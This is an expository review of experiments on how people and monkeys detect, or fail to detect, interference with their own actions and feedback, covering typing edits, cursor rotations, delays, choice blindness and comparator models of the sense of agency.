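A rotated line changes what people see while they are moving, but in 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump changed the record of a completed action. Skilled typists copied single words and saw their typing on a screen. The program sometimes inserted an error into a word they had typed correctly, and sometimes corrected an error they had made.

Logan and Crump measured error detection in two ways. They asked typists whether they had typed the word correctly, and they measured typing speed, because people tend to slow down after a mistake. This is the pattern they found:

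| What the fingers typed | What the screen showed | Typing speed afterwards | What typists tended to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | No slowing | Correct |
| Error | Error | Slowing | Error |
| Error | Correct word, after a secret repair | Slowing | Correct |
| Correct word | Error, secretly inserted | No slowing | Error |

Typing speed depended on which keys the typists had pressed, but their reports mostly depended on what appeared on the screen. They took credit for words the program had corrected and blame for errors it had inserted. In a further experiment, Logan and Crump told typists about the edits and let them attribute a word's appearance to the computer. Typists then attributed some of the inserted errors to the computer, but still tended to take credit for corrected words. One likely reason for the difference is that an unexpected error prompts people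 to check what happened, while a correct word gives them no reason to check.

Logan and Crump explain the results with two nested control loops. An outer loop chooses the words and checks whether they appear on the screen. An inner loop turns each word into keystrokes and checks them by the feel and position of the fingers. An inserted error changes only the outer loop's evidence. The inner loop's evidence could expose the edit, but typists seem to have little access to it when they report.

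Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, found a similar gap without any tampering. They analysed 14,841 typing errors from two online studies in which people typed words from dictation. After each word, participants said whether they had made an error, and the instructions stressed that corrected errors counted. In the first study, participants reported no error for 19 percent of the responses in which they had used the backspace key.

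Some of these people may have misunderstood the question or hit the wrong key, so participants in the second study typed out "yes" or "no", and anyone who had used the backspace also had to say whether they had tried to correct something. The share fell to 10 percent, but most of the people who had denied the error also denied trying to correct it. Participants made the opposite mistake in 825 trials, reporting a correction attempt although they had never pressed the backspace.

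Pinet and Nozari also checked whether typists had simply forgotten their corrections. People remember the beginning and end of a list best, so forgotten corrections should cluster in the middle of a word, but the study found no such pattern. Typists failed to report 23 percent of the corrections that produced the right word, compared with 11 percent of those that did not. Seeing a correct word on the screen might make typists think they had made no error, as seems to have happened with Logan and Crump's typists. Pinet and Nozari favor the explanation that an easy repair is both more likely to succeed and likely to finish before the typist attends to it.

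The slowing after an error shows that some process distinguished errors from correct keystrokes, but it doesn't show that the typist became more careful. In a different task, Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, controlled how long participants had to respond. Participants were less accurate after an error even when they had ample time, and they tended to repeat the same mistake.

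False information can also change what people expect their action to cause. In Kumar, Manjaly and Miyapuram's *Feedback about action performed can alter the sense of self-agency* (2014), participants learned that the left key produced one tone and the right key another. Later, a tick or a cross appeared between each key press and the tone, and 40 percent of these marks were false. Participants then said whether they had produced the tone, and the experimenters scored their answers from 0 for no to 1 for yes. The averages below come from trials in which participants pressed the correct key.

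| Mark after a correct key press | Tone that matched the key | Tone that matched the other key |
|---|---|---|
| True (tick) | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| False (cross) | 0.28 | 0.68 |

A false cross apparently persuaded people that they had pressed the other key, so they expected the other tone, and the tone they had actually produced seemed wrong. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants, the 13 people in the final analysis estimated that they had been right about 66 percent of the time, but they had actually been right about 95 percent of the time. Each experiment had only 15 people, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the reversal was large both times. People seem to have compared the tone with their expectation normally, but they reached the wrong answer because the false cross had changed what they expected.

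### A rotation that grows slowly

People may fail to report a rotation because they know nothing about it, or because they are unsure how to describe it. Werner, van Aken and colleagues (2015), in *Awareness of Sensorimotor Adaptation to Visual Rotations of Different Size*, therefore measured awareness without asking for a description. Participants first adapted to a rotated cursor. Then the cursor disappeared, and they made some movements using what they had learned and others as they had moved before the rotation. The reasoning is that people can switch off knowledge they are aware of. Awareness is the difference between the two kinds of movement, as a share of what the person learned:

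awareness = (shift when using the learning − shift when refraining) / learned shift

Suppose someone moves 40 degrees to the left when using what they learned and 10 degrees when trying not to use it. Their awareness is (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. They can't suppress the remaining 10 degrees, or 0.25 of the shift. In tests with rotations of 20, 40 and 60 degrees, awareness increased with the size of the rotation.

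*Intermanual transfer of visuomotor adaptation is related to awareness* (Werner, Strüder and Donchin, 2019) compared sudden and gradual rotations in 48 people, divided into four groups. Two groups faced the full rotation at once, 30 degrees for one and 75 for the other. For the other two groups, the rotation grew to the same sizes in 3-degree steps, with 35 seconds of reaching at each step. The sudden 75-degree group was more aware than any of the others. The gradual 75-degree group had much more trouble switching off what they had learned, even though they had learned less.

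People seem to notice a sudden departure from recent experience more readily than a large error that has built up slowly. By the last episode, participants in the gradual 75-degree group had shifted their movements by about 52 degrees, which left about 23 degrees uncorrected at the start of each movement. Pereira and colleagues' participants noticed most rotations of about that size when asked about each movement. The gradual group's final errors were therefore too large to fit the usual explanation, which is that small steps cause only small errors. On that account, the person has already corrected for much of the rotation at each step, so the error reflects the latest change and whatever correction is still missing. (A later section explains mathematically why adaptation hides this kind of drift.)

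The comparison between the 75-degree groups is imperfect because the gradual group reached the full rotation only at the end of training, so it had much less practice with it. Werner and colleagues also point out that researchers use "awareness" to mean either knowing that something has changed or knowing what has changed. Their measure concerns knowledge that people can control. Someone might suspect that the cursor was behaving strangely and still be unable to switch off the correction.

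### A delay that becomes normal

People don't notice a rotation that grows slowly, but a delay can come to seem normal even when it appears suddenly. In *Motor-Sensory Recalibration Leads to an Illusory Reversal of Action and Sensation*, Stetson, Cui and colleagues (2006) had participants press a key and say whether a flash had come before or after the press. In 60 percent of the trials in each block, the flash followed the press by a fixed delay, which was 35 milliseconds in one block (the shortest the computer allowed) and 135 milliseconds in another. In the other trials, the flash came at various times before or after the press.

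After people got used to the longer delay, the point at which "before" and "after" were equally likely moved by an average of 44 milliseconds, and in the same direction for 24 of the 25 participants. For example, a flash 30 milliseconds after the key press would usually have seemed to follow it in the first block, but to precede it in the second. People seemed to have learned that their key press caused a flash 135 milliseconds later. When a flash arrived much sooner, it seemed to come before they acted.

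Stetson and colleagues also tested whether participants were balancing their answers. Most flashes in the second block clearly came after the press, so people might have answered "before" when unsure. When judgments were requested only in trials where "before" and "after" were equally common, the shift was almost the same, at 41 milliseconds. When the key instead rose by itself and tapped the participant's finger, the shift was only 16 milliseconds. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from acting, not just from repeatedly feeling a touch followed by a flash.

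*Effect before Cause* also describes adaptation to delays of 50 to 800 milliseconds, with flashes, clicks or taps on a finger. After getting used to a click that came 200 milliseconds late, people reported that a click 25 milliseconds after their action had come before it. According to *Motor-Sensory Recalibration Modulates Perceived Simultaneity of Cross-Modal Events at Different Distances*, the adaptation reaches full strength within about 20 trials and lasts for about 35 trials after people stop acting. Adaptation may have limits, though. Stetson and colleagues found smaller average shifts for delays of 250, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds, none of them statistically distinguishable from zero.

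Getting used to a delay also changes how a touch feels. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019), in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, had people tap a sensor with one finger to make a lever touch a finger of the other hand. *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch* describes one condition in which participants experienced 500 of these touches with a 100-millisecond delay. Afterwards, the delayed touch felt weaker than a touch they hadn't caused, and an immediate touch no longer did. Delayed touches also became less ticklish, and immediate touches became more ticklish. If someone adds a constant delay and later removes it, the return to normal can therefore feel more like interference than the delay did.

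Some evidence suggests that the brain keeps a record of the old timing. Stetson and colleagues scanned participants and found that when the key press and flash seemed reversed, there was extra activity in a region at the middle of the frontal lobes that is also active when signals or responses conflict. The activity was stronger than in equally difficult trials without the illusion. They infer that the brain compares the new timing with an older version that adapts less. But participants still reported the wrong order, so any such comparison did not correct their judgment.

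### A jump during an eye movement

People move their eyes several times a second in quick jumps called *saccades*. In 1975, Bruce Bridgeman and his colleagues moved a visible target during people's saccades, and people often failed to notice even large displacements. *Detection of Stimulus Displacements Across Saccades is Capacity-Limited* gives the usual threshold for noticing as 10 to 33 percent of the saccade's size, so a target could move 1 to 3 degrees during a 10-degree saccade without the person reliably noticing. A small corrective movement follows, so the eye can still land on or near the right place.

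In 1996, Heiner Deubel and his colleagues removed the target during the saccade and showed it again shortly after the eye landed. People became much better at reporting which way the target had moved. The blank interval, which can last 50 to 300 milliseconds, adds no information about the displacement, so the brain must already have had precise information about where the eye had moved.

Deubel and his colleagues proposed that the brain assumes an object has stayed put if it finds the object soon after the eye lands. On this account, people miss a small jump because the brain attributes the mismatch to an inexact eye movement and ignores more precise information about eye position. If the object is missing when the eye lands, the brain drops this assumption and uses that information to work out where the object should be. The person can then notice that the object has moved when it reappears.

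The assumption that the world stays still may not be specific to eye movements. In *Saccadic Suppression of Displacement Does Not Reflect a Saccade-Specific Bias*, participants judged how far and in which direction a target had jumped. They often missed the jump entirely, both during saccades and when their eyes stayed still while a large pattern briefly covered the screen. A 300-millisecond blank helped in both cases. Takano, Matsumiya and colleagues (2020), in *Displacement detection is suppressed by the post-saccadic stimulus*, varied the contrast of the target before and after the saccade. As their title indicates, they attribute the loss of sensitivity to what people see just after the eye lands. Researchers agree that the blank helps, but not on how much of the effect depends on an assumption specific to saccades.

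### A choice that comes back swapped

In the experiments so far, the changes lasted a fraction of a second or altered a cursor's direction. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues replaced the entire outcome of a decision. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter usually then handed over the chosen photograph, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other one. The participant then explained the choice.

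Participants noticed only about 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to at most 26 percent. The other participants explained why they had chosen the face in front of them, and some mentioned details that only this face had, such as earrings, which could not have been the reason for their original choice. Johansson and Hall called the effect *choice blindness*.

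A choice between strangers' faces has few consequences, so participants might have had little reason to remember it or to contradict the experimenter. Politeness alone is less likely to account for their explanations about specific details. In 2010, Hall and his colleagues found the same effect with jam and tea in a supermarket. Most shoppers did not notice that their second taste or smell came from the variety they had rejected.

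People notice more swaps, though, when they first recall how they made the choice. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, and an interviewer helped some participants recall the steps of their decision in detail before asking for their reasons. These participants detected 80 percent of the swaps, compared with 33 percent without the interview. So people had information about their original choice but usually didn't use it unless prompted.

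People can also miss changes to their own speech. In 2014, Andreas Lind and his colleagues asked people to name the colour in which a word appeared. Participants heard themselves through headphones, and the experimenters sometimes replaced a word they said with a recording of them saying a different one. When the timing was good, participants missed about two thirds of the replacements, and in 85 percent of those cases they believed they had said the inserted word. Lind and his colleagues argue that speakers partly learn what they have said by listening to themselves. If so, altering the words they hear can change both the observation and their belief about the action, as the false crosses did for Kumar and colleagues' participants.

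### Knowing about the interference

Knowing about the tampering helped Logan and Crump's typists with some inserted errors, but people still correct their movements automatically even when they know the correction is unnecessary.

In 2006, Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer rotated a cursor's movement 45 degrees counterclockwise and then told participants how to compensate. The targets were 45 degrees apart, so participants only had to aim at the next target clockwise. The cursor hit the correct target at once, but over the following movements participants gradually began to overcorrect and miss on the clockwise side.

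The error makes sense if the automatic process compares the cursor with the aim of the movement and not with the goal of the task. Taking clockwise angles as positive and the correct target as 0, a movement starts out like this:

| | Angle |
|---|---|
| Aim of the hand | +45° |
| Position of the cursor after the rotation | 0° |
| Error in the task: cursor − target | 0° |
| Mismatch with the prediction: cursor − aim | −45° |

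The task error is zero, so the person has nothing to fix. But the cursor is still 45 degrees from where the movement would normally have taken it, and the person's correct understanding of the rotation doesn't remove this mismatch. The automatic process therefore shifts the hand further clockwise. If it adds 5 degrees, the hand moves to 50 degrees and the cursor to 5, which misses the target.

Mazzoni and Krakauer concluded that the implicit process overrides the explicit strategy. Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry qualified this in 2011 by letting people practise for much longer. The errors grew at first, then shrank as people adjusted their aim to compensate for the automatic correction. What people knew didn't stop the implicit process, but they could compensate for it once the errors were large enough to notice.

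In 2017, Ryan Morehead and his colleagues tested people with *clamped feedback*, in which the cursor moves outward with the hand but always at the same angle to the target. Participants knew that the direction of their movement had no effect on the cursor, and were told to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. Over many trials, their hands still drifted in the direction opposite the cursor's offset. This drift could not reduce the visible error, so it only made their reaching worse.

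Evans, Taylor and Landy's *Implicit adaptation's effect on sensorimotor and motor confidence* used the same method to test whether people notice the drift. The cursor's angle swung slowly from 10 degrees on one side of the target to 10 degrees on the other and back every 20 movements. All 20 participants drifted in the opposite direction, in the same rhythm. Their estimates of where their hand had gone followed this rhythm too, so they seem to have sensed at least some of the drift, which is more than Fourneret and Jeannerod's conclusion would allow. Half of the participants were less confident when the cursor and hand were further apart than expected, but the others showed no such pattern.

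### Correcting, noticing and explaining

Correcting, noticing and explaining therefore seem to be separate abilities. People correct rotations that they deny seeing, and they keep correcting for a cursor that they know to be false. An explanation is not good evidence of noticing, because most people in the photograph experiment gave their reasons without noticing the swap. Some experiments on language models find similar separations, which a later section describes.

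People can also notice that something is wrong without suspecting that someone or something else is in control. Kim and Yoshida (2024), in *Sense of agency at a temporally-delayed gaze-contingent display*, had eight people search for a Chinese character on a blurred screen. Only a small window was sharp, and it followed the person's gaze with a delay of up to four seconds. Their eye movement patterns changed even at delays below 200 milliseconds. As the delay grew, participants felt less in control of the window. But when they could answer that they controlled it, that they controlled it with a delay, or that a computer controlled it, they rarely chose the computer, although the instructions had mentioned this possibility.

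Participants chose the computer when the window replayed recorded eye movements, so they could recognise outside control. Their answers about the delayed window were also reasonable, because that window did follow their eyes. The experimenters had added the delay, but slow equipment could have produced the same one, and participants could not have distinguished the two causes from what they saw.

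## Does a match between prediction and outcome show who acted?

Kim and Yoshida's participants felt less control over the delayed window, but they rarely concluded that a computer was moving it. Feeling that something is wrong is evidently different from deciding who caused it. The best-known explanation of the *sense of agency*, the experience of causing an action or its effect, relies on the comparator. On this account, a person feels "I did that" when the result of a command matches the brain's prediction, and feels that something else caused the result when it doesn't.

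If both halves of this argument were right, an agent could detect interference just by looking for mismatches. Yano, Hayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Learning Model of the Sense of Agency*, put the idea into mathematical form by equating the sense of agency with a likelihood:

agency = p(result | own action)

In an experiment by Yano and colleagues, people pressed a button after a beep, and a moving square on the screen jumped after a varying delay. The researchers represent a person's prediction of the delay as a bell curve. Suppose someone expects the jump after 100 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 50. A jump after 150 milliseconds then has 61 percent of the peak likelihood, and a jump after 200 has 14 percent. If the standard deviation is 100, the jump after 200 milliseconds has 61 percent. Someone with vaguer expectations should therefore attribute a wider range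 of results to their own actions.

This likelihood doesn't account for how well the same result fits other causes. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, gives the example of placebo buttons. Many buttons at pedestrian crossings do nothing, because a timer controls the lights, but people press them and feel that they have worked. Suppose the lights change within a minute 95 percent of the time if the button works, and 90 percent of the time if it doesn't. If someone starts out thinking both are equally likely and the lights then change within a minute, as predicted, their probability that the button works should rise only from 50 percent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51 percent.

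A mismatch isn't proof of an outside cause either, as the example of the miscounted folder showed.

The comparator account is a theory of what people feel, so a button that does nothing but feels effective doesn't refute it. But the account has trouble explaining some of these feelings.

### Feeling in control before anything happens

*From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) derives two predictions from the comparator account. The sense of agency should weaken as the mismatch between the predicted and actual outcome grows, and it should arise only after the action, because the comparison requires the actual outcome.

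The first prediction has a lot of support. When people move a joystick and see a virtual hand move at a different angle, they more readily attribute the movement to someone else, and delays have a similar effect. The second prediction has less support. Dorit Wenke and her colleagues showed people a hidden arrow, then a visible arrow that pointed the same way or the opposite way, and asked them to press a left or right key in response to the visible one. A patch then appeared, and its colour depended on whether the hidden arrow had agreed with the key press, so participants could not predict the colour from the key they chose. They still felt more control over the colours that followed agreement.

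Agreeing arrows also made people respond faster, so participants may have judged their control by their speed. Chambon and Haggard tested this by changing the timing so that agreeing arrows slowed people down and caused more errors, but participants still felt more control after agreeing arrows. The feeling therefore seems to come partly from how easily a person settles on an action, before there is any result to compare. Participants had the same actual influence over the colours in both conditions, so the extra control was an illusion. Secretly steering a person's choice could make them feel more in control.

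The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed a rival account, *apparent mental causation*, in which people infer their own agency much as they infer other causes. They conclude that they caused an event if they thought of it beforehand, the thought fits the event, and no other cause seems plausible. In 1999, Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had a participant and a secret accomplice move a cursor together over pictures of small objects. The participant heard the name of an object through headphones, and the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on that object. Participants rated the stop as more intentional when they heard the name 1 or 5 seconds before it than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after.

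Nezu and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people reported feeling some control over another person's arm movements after cues that matched the movements. The participants had sent no command to those arms, so a copy of a command can't explain the feeling. But Wegner's account, which relies on an inference made after the event, doesn't easily explain why a self-produced touch feels weaker.

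Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen proposed in 2008 that the two accounts describe different levels. The *feeling of agency* is a background sense of control that depends largely on signals from movement and the senses. The *judgement of agency* is an explicit belief about who acted, and it also draws on context and general knowledge. Moore gives the example of someone who is alone in a room when their action has an unexpected effect. The effect may feel foreign, but the person will still conclude they caused it, because nobody else was there. Kim and Yoshida's results fit this distinction, since the delay weakened the feeling but rarely changed the judgement.

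Moore and Paul Fletcher suggested that the brain combines all of this evidence and gives more weight to the more reliable sources. Suppose that signals from your arm indicate that your hand went 10 degrees to the left, while the screen indicates that it went straight ahead. If the visual evidence is four times as reliable, the combined estimate is

(1 × 10 + 4 × 0)/(1 + 4) = 2 degrees to the left

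This would explain why people who trace a rotated line underestimate how far their hand has strayed. It would also make a trusted but false display especially dangerous, because the display would outweigh accurate evidence from the body.

Moore's evidence for this *cue integration* comes from *intentional binding*, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. When a key press was very likely to cause a tone, people perceived the press as happening later, closer to the expected tone, even if no tone came, so a strong prediction was enough to cause the shift. When a tone was less likely, the shift occurred only if the tone came. But binding measures agency only indirectly, and Nezu and colleagues caution that such measures don't always agree with what people report.

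### Do people compare the result with a prediction or with a goal?

When people act, they usually expect the outcome they want. If you reach for a light switch, you both want and expect the light to come on. If your finger misses the switch and the light comes on anyway, the outcome matches your goal but not the forward model's prediction, which should have been darkness because it was based on the command you actually sent. On the comparator account, you should therefore feel little agency. If you compared the outcome with your goal instead, you should feel that you turned on the light.

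Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, created this situation in two experiments with 16 people each. Participants moved a pen quickly across a tablet to hit a target on a screen. A cover hid their arm, and the cursor was invisible during the movement, so they could only feel where the pen had gone. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. After some trials, participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for the colour. The two accounts disagree about the misses:

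| Movement | Colour shown | Agency if people compare with a prediction | Agency if people compare with a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Green | High | High |
| Hit | Red (false) | Low | Low |
| Miss | Red | High | Low |
| Miss | Green (false) | Low | High |

Ratings were high after green and low after red, and it made little difference whether the movement had hit the target. In the first experiment, the data were about 10¹¹⁶ times more probable under the goal model than under the comparator model (a ratio called a *Bayes factor*). The misses in that experiment were at most 40 pixels outside the target, and a forward model might not have detected them, so the second experiment included larger misses. The estimates below come from two separately fitted models, and a larger number means a stronger effect on the ratings.

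| Experiment | Distance of the misses from the target | Effect of a colour that fitted the movement | Effect of a colour that fitted the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 40 pixels | −1.87 | 10.41 |
| 2 | Up to 40 pixels | 0.62 | 19.25 |
| 2 | 40 to 80 pixels | 4.64 | 17.95 |
| 2 | 80 to 120 pixels | 6.85 | 19.21 |

The goal clearly matters more in every row. The effect of a colour that fitted the movement grows with the size of the miss, as one would expect if people predicted the outcome too roughly to notice small errors. But Schreiner and colleagues found strong evidence against any added effect of distance, so this pattern may instead come from the numbers of trials of each kind. Suppose that people give a rating of 60 after green and 20 after red, whatever they did, and that there are three hits for every miss. If half of the colours are false, true colours get an average rating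 of (3 × 60 + 20)/4 = 50 and false ones get (3 × 20 + 60)/4 = 30, so the movement seems to matter even though it doesn't affect the ratings. If large misses were rarer than small ones, the same imbalance could explain why the effect grows with the size of the miss.

The very large Bayes factors are also easy to overinterpret, because they compare a model that includes only the goal with one that includes only the match between colour and movement. A model with a large effect of the goal and a small effect of prediction might fit better than either.

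Schreiner and colleagues consider several defences of the comparator. One is that its predictions are too imprecise to detect the misses, but they reply that predictions so poor could hardly inform people about their control. Another is that the account applies only when people can see their movement, but researchers have long applied it to key presses that cause tones. A third is that participants learned from the false colours that a wider range of movements counted as a hit. If so, their movements should have varied more in the second experiment, where false green could follow larger misses. The data were slight evidence against this, with a Bayes factor of 0.38.

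The first defence seems stronger to me than Schreiner and colleagues allow. The experiment can refute the comparator only if participants' brains registered the misses, and there is no independent evidence that they did. The researchers looked for the slowing that often follows an error and found none, perhaps because errors were so common (69 percent of movements in the first experiment and 76 percent in the second). They didn't ask participants whether they thought they had missed. They also deliberately excluded errors so large that participants would have felt their arm go the wrong way, which is where a prediction based on the command would be most useful.

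People might also simply like taking credit for success. Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate this self-serving bias from a comparison with the goal, because the intended result was always the good one. An earlier experiment by Atsushi Sato and Asako Yasuda suggests that prediction matters more. When people pressed the wrong key, they felt less agency if the tone wasn't the one that key normally produced. But Sato and Yasuda excluded errors that participants hadn't noticed, which are the cases where an intended result might hide a wrong action.

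Other experiments also found that success increases felt control. In some, people steer a dot towards a target with arrow keys while a computer secretly blocks every key press in the wrong direction. This reduces their control, yet they report feeling more of it. Logan and Crump's typists likewise took credit for words that the program had corrected. So whatever role prediction plays, people will often fail to notice interference that helps them reach their goal.

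### Which false commands does the brain copy?

Comparing results with goals can detect interference that a comparator misses. A comparator predicts the result from a copy of the command, so it misses changes made before the brain copies the command. Suppose you want to move your hand 10 centimetres and someone changes the command to add 5. If the change comes before the copy, the comparator predicts 15 centimetres and finds no mismatch when your hand moves 15, although the result differs from your goal. If the change comes after the copy, the comparator predicts 10 and also detects the interference.

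| Where the extra 5 enters | Goal | Prediction | Result | Result − prediction | Result − goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal itself | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| The command, before the copy | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| The command, after the copy | 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

If the false command enters before the copy is made, the brain copies it along with the true one, so the prediction matches the result and the comparator detects no error. Comparing the result with the goal still shows that the hand went too far, unless the tamperer has also changed the goal.

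Lawrence Mays and David Sparks developed an experiment around 1980 that shows which false commands the brain copies. A monkey looked at a central light in a dark room, and a second light flashed briefly, say 10 degrees above it. On 30 percent of trials, according to *Eye Movement Compensation and Spatial Updating in Visual Prosthetics*, the experimenters sent a current into the superior colliculus after the flash ended but before the monkey could look towards it. The superior colliculus is the mammalian counterpart of the optic tectum, where Sperry's fish combined vision with movement signals. The current moved the monkey's eyes elsewhere, say 10 degrees to the right.

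The monkey could no longer see the target and had to rely on where the flash had fallen on its retina, which was 10 degrees up. If it knew nothing about the forced movement, it should have looked 10 degrees up from its new position and missed the target by 10 degrees. Instead, it looked up and to the left, towards where the light had been. Its brain had evidently taken the forced movement into account.

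In *Interactions Between Visually and Electrically Elicited Saccades Before and After Superior Colliculus* (1983), Schiller and Sandell also stimulated the frontal eye field, an area of the cortex that helps to direct the gaze, and the area of the brainstem's abducens nucleus, whose neurons drive the muscle that turns the eye outwards. Sparks, Mays and John Porter later stimulated the pons, a part of the brainstem where cells turn the desired movement into muscle commands, in *Eye movements induced by pontine stimulation* (1987).

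| Place stimulated | Did the monkeys compensate? |
|---|---|
| Superior colliculus | Yes, on most trials |
| Frontal eye field | Yes, on most trials |
| Pons | Yes at most sites, no at others |
| Area of the abducens nucleus | Virtually never |

The compensation was fairly accurate. On a typical day, Schiller and Sandell stimulated a monkey's colliculus in 111 trials. In 42 of them the eyes ended up within 2 degrees of the target, and in another 40 within 4 degrees. In the remaining 29 the monkey didn't compensate, but the current had already moved its eyes close to the target. Compensation was less accurate on a typical day of stimulating the frontal eye field, where the current moved the eyes three times as far.

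Two explanations that don't require a copy of the command fit these results poorly. The first is that the monkeys compensated by sensing the position of their eyes through the muscles. Stimulation near the abducens nucleus also moves the eyes with the muscles, so the monkeys should have compensated there too, but they did not. The second is that the current only jolted the eyes while the original command continued and carried them to the target. Schiller and Sandell reject this because the eyes usually stopped in the wrong place before a separate corrective movement began. A jolt should also have had the same effect at the abducens nucleus.

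The simplest explanation is that the brain makes its copy between the colliculus and the abducens nucleus, probably in the brainstem. Schiller and Sandell found that monkeys could still compensate after losing either the colliculus or the frontal eye field on both sides, so neither structure can be the only source of the copy. According to the 1987 study, a site that produces no compensation must lie beyond the point where the copy branches off. In the pons, sites on either side of that point seem to lie close together.

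The abducens results are weaker evidence for this than they first seem. If Schiller and Sandell's monkeys had only lacked information about the forced movement, they should have made their planned movement from the wrong starting point. Instead, they mostly didn't try to look at the target, and after a delay they made several small eye movements that fitted neither calculation. The current may have disrupted the whole task as well as bypassing the copy.

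The monkeys could correct for a false command because their brains had copied it, but for the same reason a comparator would have detected no error in the movement. The monkeys therefore corrected best for the kind of interference that such a monitor can't detect. They could do this only because the current had not disrupted their memory of the target's location.

Such interference can also combine with the animal's own command. When Schiller and Sandell applied a weak current at about the time the monkey would have moved anyway, the movement was a weighted average of the forced and intended movements. A stronger current gave the forced movement more weight. The monkeys still corrected the result, so their brains seem to have copied the mix of true and false commands too.

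None of these experiments could show whether the monkeys felt that they had moved their own eyes, and researchers would have to ask people to learn how a false command feels. The claim that the comparator would signal no mismatch is an inference from where the copy of the command begins, and the evidence for it is good only for eye movements.

### Stimulating the human brain

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the motor cortex of patients who were awake during brain surgery. When a patient's hand moved, Penfield often asked about it, and the patient would reply, "I didn't do that. You did."

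On the comparator account, the current presumably entered after the brain had made its copy, or it moved the hand without producing one. But the patients also had no goal of moving, hadn't thought of moving beforehand, and knew that a surgeon was stimulating their brain. Wegner's account and the goal account therefore also predict that they would disown the movement. Penfield's observations show that people can disown movements that begin in their own motor cortex, but not why.

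In 2009, Michel Desmurget and his colleagues reported on seven patients whose brains they had stimulated during operations to remove tumours. Stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move a hand, an arm, a foot or their lips. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients' limbs or mouths move, but the patients firmly denied having moved.

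These results suggest that the awareness of moving depends on predictions, so researchers often cite them in support of the comparator account. But a simple comparator should have found a mismatch in both groups. The parietal patients apparently predicted a movement but got no sensory feedback from one, so they should have felt that something had stopped them. The premotor patients moved without a prediction, so they should have felt that something else had moved them, as Penfield's patients did. Instead, the patients seem to have relied on the prediction, or its absence, and ignored the sensory evidence. Perhaps the current also disrupted the comparison. With only seven patients, the study supports a role for prediction in awareness much better than a role for the match.

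A brain-machine interface lets experimenters alter the result of a command outside the body. In 2022, Andrea Serino and his colleagues studied one person with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who had an implant in the motor cortex. A computer decoded which hand movement the person was attempting. The computer could show that movement on a virtual hand and produce it in the real hand by stimulating the forearm muscles. The experimenters made this feedback either match or contradict the decoded command.

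The person felt less agency when the feedback contradicted the command. Activity in the motor cortex carried information about both the conflict and the reported agency. Here the interference came after any copy of the command, so the comparator account correctly predicts an alarm. But the contradictory feedback would also have frustrated the person's goal, so the result doesn't show whether the loss of agency came from the failed prediction or the frustrated goal. It also comes from a single participant.

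### Alarms without interference

Some people with schizophrenia have *delusions of control*, the belief that an outside force directs their movements. Moore quotes a patient who recognised the hand and fingers that picked up a pen, but said, "What they do is nothing to do with me." The neuropsychologist Christopher Frith proposed that a faulty comparator causes such experiences. If the brain fails to predict a movement properly, the patient's own action produces a mismatch, like a false alarm in a monitor, and seems to come from someone else.

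Lukitsch (2025), in *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, points out that in Frith's original version, the brain compares intentions with predicted consequences before the action has had any effect, whereas the version most researchers now use compares predicted effects with actual ones. With the earlier comparison, a false alarm could occur before any sensation arrives.

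The best evidence for a fault in prediction comes from a task in which patients did better than healthy people. In 2005, Sukhwinder Shergill and his colleagues asked people with schizophrenia to reproduce a force on their finger, as in the experiment described earlier. Healthy participants pressed too hard, but the patients were more accurate. Inattention or confusion would not make patients more accurate, but a weaker prediction would, because their brains would subtract less of the self-produced force. This evidence concerns schizophrenia in general, though, not delusions of control in particular.

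Experiments on recognising one's own hand seem at first to contradict Frith's theory, because people who disown their own actions in daily life claimed too many movements as their own in the laboratory. Moore describes a study in which participants wore gloves and saw either their own hand or an experimenter's hand on a screen. When the experimenter's hand made the same movement as theirs, patients, especially those with delusions of control, mistook it for their own more often than healthy people did. In another study, patients tolerated larger delays and distortions than healthy people before they said that the movement on the screen differed from theirs.

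An imprecise comparator could produce both errors. Suppose real interference causes a mismatch of 10 units, and the monitor raises an alarm when the mismatch exceeds 7.5. The predictions also contain random noise that follows a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of the noise | False alarms without interference | Interference missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 31% |
| 15 | 31% | 43% |

Noisier predictions cause more false alarms and hide more real interference. Cue integration, in which people give more weight to more reliable cues, also gives patients with noisy predictions a reason to trust what they see on the screen. Moore reports that patients with schizophrenia relied more on what they saw when judging their own movements, as one would expect if their internal predictions were unreliable.

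Noise still doesn't explain the delusion. Healthy people also experience movements that go wrong, and they usually blame clumsiness or faulty equipment. The patient concludes that an outside force is in control and keeps believing this despite evidence against it. On the two-level account, the comparator could at most explain why the movement feels strange, and the belief would need a further cause. There is therefore fairly good evidence that prediction works differently in schizophrenia, but much weaker evidence that this difference causes delusions of control.

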